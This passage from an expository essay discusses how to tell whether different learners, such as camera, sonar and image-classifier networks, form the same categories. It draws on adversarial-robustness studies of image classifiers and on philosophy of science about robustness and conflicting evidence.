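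The researcher then equalises the information by converting the photographs to greyscale and adjusting the red and blue objects to the same brightness. The retrained camera learner also forms only two clusters, balls and cubes, so the sensor explains the disagreement. Colour is still a real difference among the objects, since the two pigments absorb different wavelengths of light whether or not anyone is looking.

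Agreement about colour would have been more suspicious than disagreement. If the sonar learner had separated red objects from blue ones, the likely reason would be a confound, such as a thicker coat of paint on the red objects.

The sonar learner could also find a category that the camera learner misses. If half of the objects in each group were hollow, the echoes might distinguish them from the solid ones while the photographs did not. Weighing the objects would then confirm that the category was real.

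Disagreement is more serious when both learners could have found the category. Suppose the sonar learner grouped a third of the balls with the cubes, even though simple classifiers could identify the shapes from the echoes. Suppose also that the groups stayed the same when the researcher reran the learner or changed its objective. None of the five explanations would fit well, and the researcher would have good reason to doubt that the camera learner's division into balls and cubes was stable across the two sensors.

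### Agreement that breaks under pressure

Learners can also agree on ordinary examples and disagree on unusual ones. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) distinguishes agreement in most cases from agreement in all cases, which only an active search for exceptions can test. An adversarial attack is such a search, and can find faint changes like the one that made a classifier label an apple as a toaster.

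Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested classifiers on small photographs of ten kinds of object, using attacks that could change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Attacks of this strength reduced the accuracy of a group of ten ordinary classifiers to about zero. They then trained networks on four versions of each picture at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random noise and small shifts. The idea came partly from the human eye, which sees an object at varying sharpness as it moves. They also combined the predictions of several layers and several networks. The best combination correctly classified 72 per cent of the attacked pictures, and 48 per cent in a collection with a hundred kinds of object. The changes that still fooled the networks often looked meaningful to people.

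Most of this gain disappeared under stronger attacks. An attacker normally calculates which small changes would do the most damage, but the random noise and the rule for combining predictions made that calculation unreliable. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, replaced the rule with a simple average, averaged out the noise, and used the changes they found against the original system. Its accuracy fell from 62 to 11 per cent on the ten kinds of object and from 48 to 14 per cent on the hundred. (An early version of their attack had a bug that allowed changes ten times too large. Fort found it, and these are the corrected figures.)

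*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* uses the original result to argue that human-like visual categories depend on classifying consistently across resolutions. The corrected figures support the weaker claim that using several resolutions can make the changes that fool a network more meaningful to people. Tiny changes still fool such a network most of the time. Zhang and colleagues also found that some changes that fooled the network were not meaningful, and they warn that meaningful changes do not prove robustness.

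Training simple classifiers on a network's individual layers helps to locate the failure. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked a network's final output, classifiers trained on its earlier layers still mostly identified the original object. The attacker's chosen category became probable only in the last few layers. A network can therefore give the wrong answer while most of its layers still contain information about the right one. However, attacks aimed directly at the earlier layers also succeeded.

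Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked pictures with the correct labels, gives better protection. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training also leads networks to categorize pictures as people do. They searched the output of an image generator for pictures that four classifiers trained this way disagreed about, where one confidently saw a lion, for example, and another a race car. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

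The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85 to 87 per cent of the time. Each classifier predicted it only 49 to 51 per cent of the time on the pictures designed to split it from another. The average had to be near 50 per cent, because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers and exactly one of them matched each person's choice, but the results do show that none of the four was closer to people than the rest. A fairer test used 17 other classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the classifiers' margin above chance was a little over half that of people.

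Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, explored the full range of images that a network classifies as a cat. They started with random noise and adjusted it until the network's confidence exceeded 90 per cent. For an ordinary network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs of one kind of object varied in roughly 10 to 20. Many of the resulting images look like noise to people. Even the most robust of the 18 networks tested accepted far too wide a range of images. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, since people would also accept many pictures that are not natural photographs, such as cartoons, but they are very unlikely to accept noise.

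These results are evidence against the claim that networks and people share a category, but not against the category itself, because adding faint noise to a photograph of a dog doesn't change the dog. The results also weaken arguments that rely on agreement among networks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan note that an attack designed for one network often fools others, even those with different architectures, but does not fool people to a comparable degree. Networks therefore share weaknesses that ordinary photographs don't reveal. A researcher who wants to know whether learners have the same category should search for examples that they classify differently, and include people or a different sensor in the comparison.

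### Weighing conflicting results

A researcher may end up with five learners that find the division of dogs and three that don't. Counting them doesn't help, because the five may have learned from the same photo collection. In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, Stegenga (2009) argues that such conflict is the normal situation in science and that robustness offers no guidance when it occurs. Agreement among independent methods is good evidence when we have it, but scientists have no systematic way to combine the results of methods that conflict. He calls robustness "worse than useless" in such cases, because having several kinds of evidence created the problem.

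Stegenga separates inconsistency, where one method supports a claim and another supports its denial, from incongruity, where the results are not directly comparable. His example is how influenza spreads. Doctors and nurses rarely caught it without close contact with patients, which suggested that it did not travel far through the air. But on a grounded aeroplane, the seats of the infected passengers suggested that it did, and so did mathematical models of sneezes. Combining these results requires assumptions about what each implies for the others. The same is true if one learner produces two clusters of dogs, another arranges them along a smooth scale, and a classifier recovers the division from a third learner with 70 per cent accuracy.

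Probability theory can combine such results, but only if the researcher supplies the probabilities. As with the depth scans, the weight of a disagreement depends on how likely the learner was to detect a real division. Two researchers who accept all the same results could still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about that likelihood. A positive control would narrow their disagreement but not remove it. Stegenga is right that there is no general formula, but that doesn't mean nothing can be done in a particular case. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) answers him with examples from clinical research, where researchers can still aim for robustness while the evidence conflicts.

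Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros recommend finding the cause of the conflict before weighing the results. They distinguish isolated errors, such as a mistyped number, from noise and bias. More data can average out noise, but a conflict that persists usually comes from bias, and repeating the same experiments will not resolve it. They suggest tracing each result from the final claim back to the raw data and examining every choice along the way. For learners, that means comparing how the researcher selected, cropped and filtered the recordings, as well as how the networks were trained.

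Their main example also shows why failing to detect something does not prove that it doesn't exist. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Several other laboratories then looked for the waves and found nothing, but nobody knew how strong the signal should be or whether such bars could register it. By 1975 many physicists had concluded that Weber had not detected gravitational waves. A far more sensitive kind of instrument did detect them in 2015.

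### Finding out what a category depends on

A failure to agree can be more informative than another agreement, because it can reveal a condition that the result needs. In a 1996 psychology experiment, people who had worked with words associated with old age walked more slowly afterwards. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros recount that a team who could not reproduce this effect in 2012 proposed that it had appeared only when the experimenters knew which participants had seen the words. Houkes and colleagues give a similar example from computer models of how scientists share information. When one model failed to reproduce an earlier model's findings, its makers could identify the assumptions responsible, and so specify what kind of scientific community the earlier findings applied to.

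Suppose the photograph learners divide both adult dogs and puppies into the two groups, but the depth-scan learner reproduces the division only among adults. This partial failure suggests that the adults differ in body shape, and that the photograph learners sort puppies by something the scanner cannot register, such as coat markings. Full agreement would have left open which feature mattered. The researcher can test this explanation of the failure by scanning the same puppies every month. If the explanation is right, the scan learner should begin to separate them as they grow, into the same two groups that the photograph learners found from the start.
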